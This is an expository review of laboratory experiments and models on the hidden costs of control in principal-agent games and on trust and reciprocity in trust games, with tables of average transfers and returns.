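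With imaginary points, free transfers in C10 were 27.8 points, double the 13.8 in the first Jena repetition, which had a similar mix of students. Controlled transfers rose only from 14.7 to 20.6. Students lose nothing by giving away imaginary points, so they gave more in both cases, but especially when free, which left them more to withhold when controlled. Someone who answers a questionnaire about a strict employer may make the same mistake, overestimating how hard she would work if he trusted her and therefore how much effort he would lose by controlling her.

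The flat fee also helps to separate resentment from greed, which the paid game could not do. Agents earned nothing extra by giving less, yet 44 to 46 percent still gave less when the principal controlled them. Greed cannot explain this result, which suggests that many people think a controlling principal deserves less. But giving less did not cost the principal any money either.

Ploner and colleagues suggest that playing for money makes people think of a market, where terms and minimums are ordinary, while a flat fee makes the exchange feel more like a favour. Their experiment fits this idea but doesn't test it directly. The idea also doesn't explain the Zurich results, since Falk and Kosfeld's students played for real money and still reacted more strongly to a minimum of 5 than the Jena students who received a flat fee. In Zurich, 53 percent of agents cut their transfer by more than 5 points,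 compared with 26 percent in Jena with the flat fee.

### When agents have more to withdraw

Kessler and Leider tried to produce a net loss from control. They concluded that control leaves a principal worse off only if four conditions hold: agents would give a lot without it; the minimum is low; the principal alone imposes the minimum, and only on the agent; and the agent rarely uses control herself when she is the principal.

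Their main experiment had 464 student participants at the University of Pennsylvania. Each played 20 rounds, with a randomly drawn partner and role (principal or agent) in every round. Payoffs worked as in Zurich, but the minimum was only 4 points, and agents chose after learning the principal's decision.

Kessler and Leider expected that agents who gave little could not reduce their giving by much, so they added a step to make people more generous. Before each round, the two players could make a nonbinding agreement that whoever became the agent would give 40 points, the amount that makes their earnings equal. The agreement took effect only if both players asked for it, and about 80 percent of participants asked for it in a typical round.

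Among pairs with an agreement, agents gave 29.3 points on average when free and 23.6 when controlled. The principal receives twice what the agent gives, so control reduced the principal's earnings by about 11 points on average. Many agents who would have given 40 points when free gave only the minimum when controlled. Among pairs without an agreement, control raised the average transfer.

But people chose whether to make an agreement, so the pairs that made one may have contained more generous people to begin with. Kessler and Leider therefore ran extra sessions in which another 94 students first played without being able to make an agreement. On average, free agents gave only 16.4 points and controlled agents 14.9, and the difference was not statistically significant. These averages are close to those from Jena with a minimum of 5, which supports the view that Zurich stood out because its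 free agents were so generous.

Besides raising transfers, the agreement may have made control more insulting. An agent who has just promised 40 points, and whose partner then insists on at least 4, can reasonably feel that he disregarded her promise. Falk and Kosfeld's agents had made no promise. This added insult might therefore explain part of the net loss in Pennsylvania, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of more generous transfers.

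Kessler and Leider tested a higher minimum, 10 points instead of 4, with another 94 students. Among pairs with an agreement, control barely changed the average transfer, which was 29.5 points without it and 28.2 with it. Control still reduced the share of agents who gave 40 or more, from 57 percent to 46 percent, but the higher minimum made low givers transfer enough extra to make up for most of that loss. The C20 treatment in Zurich had shown a similar balance. Kessler and Leider infer that an employer should worry about a net loss mainly when he can enforce very little.

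### Rules that apply to both sides

Kessler and Leider wanted to know whether people's response to a rule depends on who has to follow it and how it is made. A firm can, for example, require only its ordinary staff to arrive by nine or include managers too, and it can announce the rule or negotiate it with a union. The question came from research on procedural fairness, which suggests that people accept decisions more readily when the same rule applies to everyone and they have a say in it.

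One study compared three ways of imposing the minimum of 4. In the baseline, the principal decided whether to restrict the agent. In the mutual version, one player decided before either knew who would be the agent, and the minimum, if imposed, applied to whoever got that role. In the consent version, the minimum applied only if both players had asked for it before learning their roles.

The mutual version changes the timing of the decision as well as its fairness. To check whether timing mattered, Kessler and Leider ran another version in which players also decided before knowing their roles, but could restrict only the other person. Agents behaved almost exactly as in the baseline, so timing made little difference. The averages below combine the baseline with this version and cover pairs that had agreed on 40 points.

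| How the minimum came about | Other player did not ask for it | Other player asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Mutual | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Consent | 19.8 | 22.2 |

The fall in the mutual version is less than half the fall in the baseline and is not significant in a simple comparison. Some of Kessler and Leider's regressions still show a fall, so a shared minimum probably weakens the reaction but does not reliably remove it.

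In the consent version, agents gave more when their partner had asked for the minimum. Kessler and Leider take this as evidence that control works best when both sides agree to it. But much of the difference comes from how little agents gave when their partner had not asked for the minimum, an average of 19.8. When neither player had asked, agents gave 27.0, about as much as in the other versions. Agents who had asked for a minimum when their partner had not brought the average down. Kessler and Leider suggest that such an agent may have suspected her partner of planning to give very little if he became the agent, and punished him for it. So part of the apparent benefit of asking for control comes from agents giving less when their partner rejects a rule they want.

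Consent also does not appear to have made people more generous. As the right-hand column shows, agents whose partner had asked for the minimum gave roughly the same amount in all three versions. In the consent version, a principal lost nothing by asking for it.

*Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* uses a game with three roles, in which the principal and the agent have the same financial interest and control limits how much the agent can repay an investor. Control had hidden costs there too, but they were smaller when control came through impersonal rules. This fits the EX10 treatment in Zurich, where agents showed no sign of resenting a minimum that no principal had chosen.

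### Who reacts, and whether principals learn

Kessler and Leider's participants played both roles, so their own use of control can be compared with their response to it. The typical participant imposed the minimum in two thirds of her baseline rounds as principal. Among pairs with an agreement, participants who used control less often than that gave about 6 points less when they were controlled, while those who used it at least that often hardly reacted.

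People who dislike being controlled might have learned from that experience not to control others, so their attitude could be a result of the game. To check this, Kessler and Leider sorted participants by their first decision as principal, looked only at how they behaved afterwards as agents, and found the same pattern. They suggest that a chief executive can therefore feel comfortable controlling middle managers who control their own staff, but a one-hour session with students is weak evidence for advice about executives.

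Unlike Falk and Kosfeld's single round, the repeated rounds also gave principals a chance to discover that control was costing them money, but they did not take it. Among pairs with an agreement in the baseline, participants asked for the minimum more often in the last five rounds than in the first five. Learning would have been difficult because a participant was principal in only about half of the ten rounds, met a randomly drawn partner each time, and never found out what that partner would have given under the other choice. If one agent gave 4 points under control and the next gave 40 when free, the principal could easily attribute the difference to luck.

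## Why being controlled can lower effort

Researchers disagree about why an agent gives less under a minimum that she was already willing to exceed. She may infer from the control that most people are selfish, or that this principal's good opinion is not worth having. She may also find the control unkind, feel that she now owes him less, or dislike losing a choice. Each of these would lower transfers in Falk and Kosfeld's game, so to tell them apart, researchers need experiments that vary who imposes the control or what that person knows.

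### Control as news about other people

A new employee who doesn't know how hard her colleagues work may infer this from how the boss treats them. If he sets a strict minimum, he has presumably seen a lot of shirking. Sliwka (2007) built a model on this inference in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*.

The model has three types of agent. Selfish agents care only about their own money, and fair agents also care about the principal's. Sliwka calls both types steadfast, because nothing changes their attitude. Conformists are unsure how people should behave. They act fairly if they believe most steadfast agents are fair, and selfishly otherwise.

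Let *k* be the share of conformists among all agents, and *q* the share of fair agents among the steadfast ones. The principal has learned from earlier employees whether *q* is above or below one half. The agent knows her own type but not *q*, so she tries to infer *q* from the principal's decision.

In Falk and Kosfeld's game, a selfish agent gives the least she can, and a fair one gives some amount *e* above the minimum *m*, controlled or not. Suppose conformists take freedom as a sign that *q* is high and control as a sign that it is low. If the principal leaves agents free, each conformist gives *e* instead of *m*, but each selfish agent gives 0 instead of *m*. Freedom therefore raises the average transfer when

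*k*(*e* − *m*) > (1 − *k*)(1 − *q*)*m*

The right-hand side is smaller for an optimistic principal, who knows that *q* is high and has fewer selfish agents to worry about. For example, let *m* be 10, *e* be 30 and *k* be 20 percent, and let *q* be either 0.7 or 0.3. The average transfers are then:

| What the principal knows | Leaves agents free | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.7 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
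| *q* = 0.3 | 13.2 | 14.8 |

The optimist does better by leaving agents free and the pessimist by controlling them, so conformists are right to read the decision as a sign of *q*. This is a separating equilibrium, in which principals with different information act differently and nobody gains by deviating. It exists even though control would never hurt the principal if everyone knew *q*.

The equilibrium exists only if the share of conformists is moderate. In this example, if they make up less than about 13 percent of agents, even the optimist controls, because too few agents respond to his trust. If they make up more than about 26 percent, the pessimist also leaves agents free, hoping to pass for an optimist, so agents who are left free can't infer which type they face.

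The Zurich results fit this condition badly. Conformists are the only agents in the model who give less under control, and in C10 57 percent of agents gave less, which lowered the average transfer by 7.7 points. A minimum of 10 could have raised the average by at most 4.3 points through the other 43 percent, even if all of them had been selfish. A pessimistic principal who foresaw these reactions would have left agents free, yet 29 percent of principals controlled. Perhaps they did not foresee them, since the controlling principals in C5 badly underestimated how much free agents would give, but in that case control reveals pessimism only because principals make mistakes.

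A student randomly assigned the role of principal also has no earlier employees to learn from. But Sliwka notes that his result still holds if the principal and agent each start with their own, equally good impression of what people are like. He also argues that the game's anonymity supports his explanation, because a principal who knows nothing about the agent cannot distrust her in particular. The principal's decision can therefore only reflect his view of the participants in general.

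In a firm, control may also affect who stays. Selfish employees lose most from control, so more of them may leave. Sliwka shows that if conformists look only at their own colleagues, and control drives out enough selfish employees, the fair employees become a majority and the conformists follow them. Control would then improve conduct through conformity, the mechanism that otherwise makes control harmful.

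### Giving the principal something to know

*Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (Danilov and Sliwka, 2013) tested the idea by giving some principals real information about other agents. At the University of Cologne, 60 students played C10 in its usual form. Another 56 played a version in which each principal first saw what ten agents had given in an earlier session. Agents knew that their principal had seen these figures but did not see the figures themselves.

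| Principal | Free | Controlled | Change under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 24.7 | 22.2 | −2.6 |
| Informed | 20.8 | 16.2 | −4.6 |

The fall is significant only when principals were informed. Danilov and Sliwka reason that a principal who imposes such a low minimum has probably seen many agents give less than 10. However, the fall is only two points larger with informed principals, and each version had about 30 agents. The difference between the two controlled averages is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Agents with uninformed principals also showed a significant hidden cost once the disciplining effect was removed, although these principals had no more evidence about other people than the agents did.

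Their other game supports the idea better. The principal chose between a fixed wage and a bonus paid only if a project succeeded, and the agent chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of success. Average effort under the fixed wage was 35.4 with uninformed principals and 52.9 with informed ones. Agents apparently concluded that an informed principal who offered the fixed wage had seen others work hard for it.

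In a follow-up, the principal had to pay 2 euros to use the bonus. Under the bonus, agents put in less effort for informed principals (35.0) than for uninformed ones (46.9). Without the charge, informed principals had, if anything, got slightly more effort under the bonus. The charge did not affect the agents' own pay, but it changed what they could infer, because a principal who pays extra to avoid a fixed wage has probably seen people abuse it. This pattern is hard to explain unless agents learn something from the principal's choice.

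Danilov and Sliwka also asked outsiders to guess how much effort an informed principal had seen under the fixed wage. The average guess was 62 among outsiders who knew that he had chosen the fixed wage and 49 among those who knew that he had chosen the bonus. So people do draw the inference that Sliwka's model requires, though it may account for only a small part of the reaction to a minimum.

### A principal worth impressing

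People like others to think well of them, and they value some people's good opinion more than others'. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2008), in *Pride and Prejudice*, used this desire for esteem to explain the hidden cost of control. They argue that a principal who controls the agent signals that he is "not worth impressing".

Leaving the agent free suggests that the principal is altruistic, and the agent cares more about an altruist's opinion of her. An altruistic agent therefore wants to show him that she is altruistic too. This takes a large gift, because a selfish agent could easily imitate a small one. If he controls her, his opinion matters less to her and she keeps more of her money.

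In Sliwka's model the agent learns about people in general, whereas here she learns about one principal. If head office imposed a minimum, for example, a worker might think less of her colleagues but would have no reason to think less of her own supervisor.

Sliwka objected that esteem is an unlikely motive in an anonymous game. The principal never finds out who the agent was, so the agent cannot enjoy the principal's admiration afterwards. This doubt is reasonable but not conclusive, because the principal does learn how much he received, and some people may care what a stranger thinks of whoever sent it.

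### Why freedom is not obviously kind

The standard theories of reciprocity don't support the simpler explanation that control is unkind and people repay unkindness, though the complaints of distrust from Falk and Kosfeld's agents suggest it. In these theories, an act's kindness depends on what the person doing it expects the other to end up with, compared with what he could have given her instead.

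An agent who gives 30 points when free and 12 when controlled keeps 90 points in the first case and 108 in the second. A principal who foresees this knows that leaving her free will make her 18 points poorer. By the standard definition of kindness, he is being unkind, so she has no reason to reward him. The theory therefore cannot explain why she gives more when he leaves her free.

Von Siemens (2011), in *Intention-Based Reciprocity and the Hidden Costs of Control*, solved this problem by assuming that the principal does not know whether the agent is selfish or reciprocal. A selfish agent keeps 120 points when free and 110 when controlled, so leaving her free is kind to her. A reciprocal agent knows that the principal cannot tell which type she is, so she judges his decision by its average kindness to both types.

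Von Siemens scores a decision as +½ if it gives an agent the better of the two possible results and −½ if it gives her the worse. If a share *r* of agents are reciprocal, the average kindness of leaving an agent free is

*r*(−½) + (1 − *r*)(+½) = ½ − *r*

Leaving agents free is kind as long as the share of reciprocal agents, *r*, is less than half, because most agents will then take advantage of the freedom. In that case, a reciprocal agent gives a lot if her concern for reciprocity, multiplied by ½ − *r*, outweighs the money she gives up.

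The scores ignore how much each agent gains or loses. In the example, a selfish agent earns 10 points more under freedom and a reciprocal one 18 fewer. If kindness is measured by average earnings, freedom is kind only when fewer than about 36 percent of agents are reciprocal. Von Siemens acknowledges that the limit depends on the definition of kindness and that some definitions allow a majority to be reciprocal. Only such a definition fits the Zurich results, where most agents gave less when controlled. In the paid games in Jena and Trento, between 23 and 45 percent did so, which fits the simple version.

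Two other predictions fit the evidence less well. In the model, reciprocal agents give exactly the minimum when the principal controls them, but controlled agents in Zurich gave between 5 and 8 points more on average. A preference for equality could explain the extra points. The model also implies that reciprocal people are more eager than selfish ones to control others when they are principals, because they dislike being kind to agents who mostly won't repay them. Kessler and Leider found roughly the opposite, that the participants who reacted most to control were those who seldom used it themselves.

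Von Siemens discusses an alternative definition by Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel, which judges the principal's kindness by the most the agent could keep. She could keep 120 points when free and only 110 when controlled, so leaving agents free is kind to all of them, and the principal's ignorance no longer matters. Von Siemens objects that this definition counts a decision as kind even when it predictably leaves the agent worse off. But people may well judge kindness this way. A host who tells guests to take anything they like from the fridge seems generous even if they take nothing.

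Reciprocity and signalling accounts make different predictions about people who know each other well. A worker with ten years' experience can learn little about her colleagues or her boss from a new minimum effort requirement, so signalling accounts predict a weak reaction. But if she reacts out of reciprocity, because she finds control unkind, von Siemens argues that her experience should not weaken her reaction.

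However, intentions alone may be a weak motive. Dato and Friehe (2024) separated intentions from outcomes in an experiment on reciprocity and found that outcomes mattered far more, although kind intentions strengthened the effect of a good outcome. In the control game, the agent has her 120 points whatever the principal decides, so if she rewarded him for leaving her free, she would be responding largely to his intention.

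### Guilt and low expectations

Control might also lower transfers even when the agent doesn't resent it. Some people feel guilty when they give someone less than they think he expects, which economists call guilt aversion. If the agent sees the minimum as a sign that the principal expects little, she can give little without feeling guilty.

In a simple version, suppose she believes that he expects a transfer of *E*. Her satisfaction from giving *x* is

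120 − *x* − *g* · max(*E* − *x*, 0)

where *g* measures how much guilt she feels for each point by which she falls short. If *g* is greater than 1, falling short by a point hurts more than giving it, so she gives exactly *E*. An agent who thinks that principals expect 25 points from free agents and 12 from controlled ones will therefore give 13 points less under control. Falk and Kosfeld's principals did expect less if they chose control, so an agent who infers low expectations is on average right.

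Schnedler and Vadovic sketched an explanation based on guilt, in which controlled agents give less because they believe less is expected of them. Von Siemens objects that guilt could also produce the opposite result. If everyone believed that principals expect more from controlled agents, guilt-averse agents would give more under control, and those beliefs would also be correct. Guilt explains why agents live up to expectations, but not why control lowers those expectations.

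Telling agents directly what their principal expects would help test this account. Kessler and Leider's agreements to give 40 points came close to this, and control still reduced transfers there. But agents may have taken the minimum as a sign that the principal no longer expected 40 points.

### Control by an outsider

The impaired self-determination that Frey and Jegen described does not depend on what the agent thinks of the principal. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan hold that people need to feel that their actions are their own. If that need explains the reaction to control, people should react badly to a minimum no matter who imposes it.

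The EX10 treatment in Zurich, where the rules imposed the minimum, seemed to be evidence against this explanation. But Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, point out that EX10 agents never had a wider choice to lose. They therefore added a third student to decide whether to impose the minimum of 10, who received 5 dollars for taking part and gained nothing from the agent's transfer.

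The participants were 235 students at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. The ordinary C10 game had 38 agents and the third-party version had 53. Agents in both versions used the strategy method.

| Who decided | Controlled | Free | Gave less when controlled | Gave the same | Gave more when controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 17.5 | 21.2 | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Third party | 18.0 | 12.9 | 4% | 42% | 55% |

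Only two of the 53 agents gave less when the third party controlled them, and the hidden cost that was significant when the principal decided was undetectable. Most of the agents who gave more moved up to exactly 10. As standard theory predicts, the minimum raised the average transfer, by about 5 points.

Agents lost the same choices in both versions, so a dislike of losing them cannot explain why their reactions differed so much. Burdin and colleagues also gave everyone a psychological questionnaire, and agents who scored high on the wish for autonomy were no more likely than others to give less when controlled. They warn that the sample may be too small to reveal such a link, and note that picking a number on a screen offers little self-determination in the first place. A nurse who has her own way of settling patients may care much more about a rule that takes it away.

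The third-party version of the experiment does not distinguish between esteem, reciprocity and guilt as explanations. All three predict that the hidden cost will disappear when someone other than the principal decides whether to control the agent, because in each the agent responds to what the principal's own decision reveals or does.

Burdin and colleagues count the result against Sliwka. They argue that if control reveals that most people are selfish, it should do so whoever imposes it. But in Sliwka's model, leaving agents free is a convincing signal because it would cost a pessimistic principal money. The third party loses nothing either way and has not seen how other agents behave, so the agent has little reason to infer anything from its decision.

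Rules that apply to everyone are harder to explain with Sliwka's account. A general rule should reveal a low opinion of people at least as clearly as a restriction on one person, yet it had the smaller hidden cost in *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*. This suggests that agents react partly because they take a restriction personally. Principals nevertheless restricted agents less often when they could only do so through a general rule.

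### Punishing control or rewarding restraint

*Three studies on the determinants of control aversion* points out that a control-averse agent may be punishing the principal for controlling her or rewarding him for not doing so, and that her behaviour would look the same either way. Telling the two apart requires knowing what she would have given if the principal had been given no choice.

Two experiments offer an estimate of that amount, and they point in opposite directions.

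| Who decided on the minimum of 10 | With the minimum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal, Zurich | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| Rules of the game, Zurich | 28.7 | not tested |
| Principal, Amherst | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| Third party, Amherst | 18.0 | 12.9 |

In Zurich, agents gave much less when the principal had chosen the minimum than when the rules set it, which looks like punishment. In Amherst, agents gave almost the same under the minimum whoever had imposed it, but without a minimum they gave 8.4 points more if the principal had made the decision. This looks like a reward, as Burdin and colleagues conclude. Three years earlier, however, *Third-Party vs. Second-Party Control* (Burdin, Halliday and Landini, 2015) had attributed the reaction to punishment.

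The two interpretations lead to different advice. In 2015 the researchers suggested that firms leave control to salaried supervisors who do not share in the profits, so that workers have no reason to retaliate. In 2018 they advised the principal to keep the power to control but not use it. The Amherst averages support the later advice, since principals earned about 42 points when they left agents free and 36 when a third party imposed the minimum. However, when the principal himself decided, the difference between trusting and controlling agents was not significant at the 5 percent level.

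Neither estimate provides a neutral baseline. The EX10 agents had only one case to consider. In Amherst, agents may have taken a third party's decision not to set a minimum as a sign that giving nothing was fine. A referee raised this possibility, which would lower free transfers in the third-party version and make ordinary ones look like a reward. Burdin and colleagues answer that a principal who sets no minimum would send the same message, yet agents gave him more. But the principal is risking his own money and the third party only someone else's, so agents may well interpret the two decisions differently.

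The estimates are also imprecise. The difference between the two free transfers in Amherst is barely significant (p = 0.044). Under a minimum that the principal had not chosen, transfers were 28.7 points in Zurich but 18.0 in Amherst, a gap about as large as the effects the two experiments are meant to explain.

A principal deciding whether to control doesn't need to know whether agents punish control or reward restraint, because what he gains or loses by controlling depends only on the difference between the two transfers. The distinction matters more to an employer who has never set a minimum. If agents reward restraint, only workers who know that he could have controlled them and chose not to will reward him.

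## Trust games: does being trusted make people trustworthy?

If agents reward a principal for choosing not to control them, his trust helps produce the good conduct he hoped for. In the trust game, unlike Falk and Kosfeld's control game, one player trusts another by handing over money that the recipient is free to keep. Economists have run the trust game far more often, and some have added a fine that the trusting player can choose whether to threaten.

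### The game and its usual result

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) put participants in two rooms and gave each ten one-dollar bills. Each sender in room A could pass any number of these bills to an anonymous receiver in room B. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the receiver decided how much of the tripled amount to return. Each pair played once, and not even the experimenters could tell who had made which decision.

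If the sender passes on *s* dollars and the receiver returns *r*, they end with

sender: 10 − *s* + *r*

receiver: 10 + 3*s* − *r*

Suppose he sends $5. He has $5 left, and she receives $15, which brings her to $25. If she returns $7, he ends with $12 and she with $18, both more than they started with. If she returns nothing, he loses half his money. He breaks even when she returns a third of the tripled amount, and they end up equal when she returns two thirds.

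A receiver who cares only about her own money returns nothing. A sender who foresees this sends nothing, so each goes home with $10. They could have had $20 each if he had sent everything and she had returned $20.

Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) reports that 30 of the 32 senders in the original experiment sent money. On average, senders sent $5.16 and receivers returned $4.66. In a second version, new participants saw these results before playing, and the averages rose to $5.36 sent and $6.46 returned. The design left no room for reputation, binding promises or threats, so Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour and that people count on it when they trust a stranger.

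Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications of the game with more than 23,000 participants. They found that people sent less when chance determined their payment and when they played against a simulated partner. Receivers returned less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the experimenter multiplied the transfer by a smaller number. Hiding decisions from the experimenter made no significant difference, which suggests that people were not sending money just to impress the experimenter.

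An earlier version of this meta-analysis, *Cultures of Kindness*, covered 84 repetitions. Differences in experimental procedure explained about 40 percent of the variation in trust and 30 percent in trustworthiness. Comparing averages from two trust games is therefore a poor way to judge which group is more trustworthy, unless the games had the same rules.

### Why a return does not prove that trust caused it

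A receiver who returns $7 out of $15 may be repaying the sender's trust, but she may also dislike being much richer than he is. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, each dollar she returns while ahead costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2. If β, her dislike of being ahead, is above one half, she returns money until they have equal amounts, at *r* = 2*s*.

This receiver returns more to senders who send more, but that alone doesn't show gratitude. She would return the same amount if a machine had taken *s* dollars from the sender and given her three times as much. The sender's motives are just as uncertain. Each dollar he sends gives a stranger three, so he might send money out of generosity, without expecting anything back.

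Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, complained that economists had overlooked this. For example, a survey by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had cited ordinary trust games as evidence of reciprocity. Cox uses "reciprocity" only for a generous act that responds to another, and he designed three games to separate it from unconditional kindness. A different group of University of Arizona students played each game.

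Game A is the usual trust game, played with certificates instead of dollar bills. In game B, the receiver cannot return anything, so whatever the sender gives her is a gift. In game C, the sender makes no decision. The two players start with the amounts that a pair in game A had after the transfer, and the receiver decides how much to hand over. If a sender in game A sent $5, the matching pair in game C starts with $5 and $25. The receiver in game C has no favor to return, because her partner has done nothing for her. Cox did not tell her that another pair's decision had determined the amounts, in case she rewarded her partner for another sender's kindness.

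Trust and reciprocity are then what remains after subtracting generosity:

trust = amount sent in A − amount sent in B

reciprocity = amount returned in A − amount returned in C

| Game | Pairs | Average sent | Average returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual trust game | 32 | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| B: receiver cannot return money | 30 | $3.63 | – |
| C: sender has no decision | 32 | – | $2.06 |

By this measure, trust accounts for $2.34 of the money sent and reciprocity for $2.88 of the money returned. Generosity explains about 60 percent of what senders gave and about 40 percent of what receivers returned.

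The evidence for trust is solid, since Cox found a significant difference between games A and B in all three statistical tests. The evidence for reciprocity is weaker. The difference in average returns was significant (p = 0.018), but a test based on ranks was borderline (p = 0.061), and a test comparing the whole distributions showed no significant difference (p = 0.219).

Cox's referees raised two objections. The first was that a sender in game A might fear feeling betrayed if he gets nothing back, and so send less than he would as a pure gift. Game B would then overstate the generosity in game A, and the true amount of trust would be larger than $2.34. The second, which is harder to answer, was that subtraction makes sense only if people have the same preferences in all three games, but each game might remind them of a different rule about what is fair. Cox left this question to later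 researchers.

### Chosen and forced trust

Cox's comparison of games A and C also bears on the dispute between outcome-based and intention-based theories, which McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) distinguish in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*. Outcome-based theories treat the intentions that players attribute to one another as unnecessary to explain behaviour. The two kinds of theory make different predictions about forced trust, where the first player has no choice but to rely on the receiver. Outcome-based theories predict that she will treat him as she would if he had chosen to trust her, while intention-based theories predict that she will return less, because he has shown her no trust.

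Game C removes the transfer as well as the sender's choice. With forced trust, the receiver still sees the sender give up money and gets three times that amount. In game C, the experimenter gives her more than him, and she may regard all of it as her own. Some of the $2.88 might therefore reflect a feeling that the money is partly his, which she could have without caring about his intentions.

Evidence from a related game suggests that intentions do matter when people respond to unkindness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Cox cites a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount in which people refused less often when the proposal came from chance than when it came from the player who stood to gain.

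### Reciprocity among online participants

Two teams have repeated Cox's three games with people recruited online, and both confirmed only half of his result. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, used workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with the same number of pairs as Cox but $1 for each player instead of $10. Senders sent 62 cents in game A and 36 cents in game B, which is clear evidence of trust. Receivers returned 63 cents in game A and 54 cents in game C, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

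In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They too found that senders sent less when receivers could not return anything, and that receivers did not return significantly less when the sender had made no decision.

Receivers on Mechanical Turk were no less trustworthy than the Arizona students. In game A, they returned 63 cents for each dollar of the starting amount, compared with 49 cents in Arizona. But in game C, where the partner had done nothing for them, online receivers still gave 54 cents per dollar, while the Arizona students gave only 21. Reciprocity therefore explains little of what the online receivers returned in game A.

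Receivers may have been more generous online because giving away half of a dollar cost them only 50 cents. The difference in participants may also have contributed, which would fit Johnson and Mislin's finding that students return less.

Mayo and colleagues also looked for other explanations. About half of those who started the experiment dropped out, but the pattern of dropouts was similar in games B and C. Only the result involving game B matched Cox's. Differences in how well people understood the instructions did not explain the result either. When the researchers allowed for how long receivers had waited and how fast they decided, they found weak evidence of reciprocity (p = 0.070). With 32 receivers in each game, they could have missed a moderate effect.

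Reciprocity accounted for about 58 percent of what receivers returned in Arizona and about 14 percent on Mechanical Turk, where its effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People in all these experiments returned money they could have kept, but it is much less certain that they did so because someone had trusted them.

### What senders get back

A sender profits from trust only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the averages.

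| Experiment | Sent | Returned | Share of tripled amount | Sender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, first version | $5.16 | $4.66 | 30% | −$0.50 |
| Berg and colleagues, earlier results shown | $5.36 | $6.46 | 40% | +$1.10 |
| Cox, game A | $5.97 | $4.94 | 28% | −$1.03 |
| Mayo and colleagues, game A | $0.62 | $0.63 | 34% | +$0.01 |

On average, senders in trust games come close to breaking even and often lose a little. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that many studies have replicated the original loss. They observe that senders who saw trust purely as an investment would be repeatedly making bad investments. Cox's game B offers a possible explanation, because people who send $3.63 as a gift don't expect to profit from it.

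Senders also took a large risk that the averages don't show. Thirteen of Cox's senders sent all $10, and of those, four got nothing back and three got $20. Of the 26 receivers in game A who were sent any money, nine kept all of it.

Sending more does bring more money back, but not clearly a larger share. Because the amount sent is tripled, a receiver who always returns a third will return $5 if the sender gives up $5 and $10 if he gives up $10, even though the larger transfer hasn't changed how he responds. In one of Mayo and colleagues' analyses, each extra cent sent went with about one extra cent returned, which is a third of the three cents the receiver got. If being trusted more made people more trustworthy, the share returned should rise with the amount sent. Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005) tested this in *When Punishment Fails*, with 532 students at George Mason University, and found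 that receivers did not return a significantly different share to senders who had sent them a lot.

### Adding a fine

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, asked whether the threat of a fine makes receivers less trustworthy. Both players started with 10 units of money, and the receiver again got three times what the sender transferred. Along with his transfer, the sender stated how much he wanted back. In one version of the game, this was only a request. In the other, he could also commit himself to a fine of 4 units if the receiver returned less than he had asked for. She knew whether she faced the fine before she decided how much to return. The sender did not receive the fine, so he could profit from it only if it led her to return more.

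Unlike Falk and Kosfeld's minimum, a fine still lets the receiver return nothing, though she must then pay 4 units. If the sender wants 3 units back, a selfish receiver will return them, because that costs less than the fine. If he wants 12, she will keep them and pay the fine.

Fehr and List (2004) point out in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* that the fine should nevertheless help a sender who faces selfish receivers. He can send 2 units, ask for 4 and threaten the fine. Returning 4 units costs the receiver no more than the fine would, so she loses nothing by complying. If she does, both players end with 12 units instead of 10.

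| | No fine available | Fine imposed | Fine available but forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Average returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of tripled amount returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Sender's final earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Receivers returned the smallest share when the sender threatened to fine them and the largest when the sender could have threatened a fine but did not. A third of those threatened returned nothing, while everyone whose sender chose not to threaten a fine returned something.

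The column with no fine available provides the baseline that the experiments in Zurich and Amherst lacked, because receivers in that condition could neither resent a threat nor appreciate a sender's restraint. Compared with them, receivers returned about 10 percentage points less when the sender imposed the fine and 7 points more when the sender could have imposed it but chose not to. Receivers therefore seem both to punish distrust and to reward restraint.

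The groups were small, however, and senders chose whether to use the fine. Those who did not use it also sent more, 8.7 units compared with 6.8. The share returned was 30.3 percent with the fine and 47.6 percent without it, a difference just short of the usual level of significance (p = 0.054). When Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the size of the transfer and of the request, the fine was still associated with a significant drop of about 4.6 units in the amount returned.

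Much of the damage came from greedy requests, in which the sender asked for more than two thirds of the tripled amount and so would end up richer than the receiver. Receivers of such requests returned 22 percent when the sender imposed the fine and 60.1 percent when he had chosen not to. When the request was for two thirds or less, they returned 35.2 and 43 percent, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.603). Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that a sanction destroys goodwill when it reveals selfish intentions but leaves it intact when people consider it fair. Their data support the claim about selfish sanctions better than the claim about fair ones, because a fall of 8 points is not negligible and the sample was too small to rule it out.

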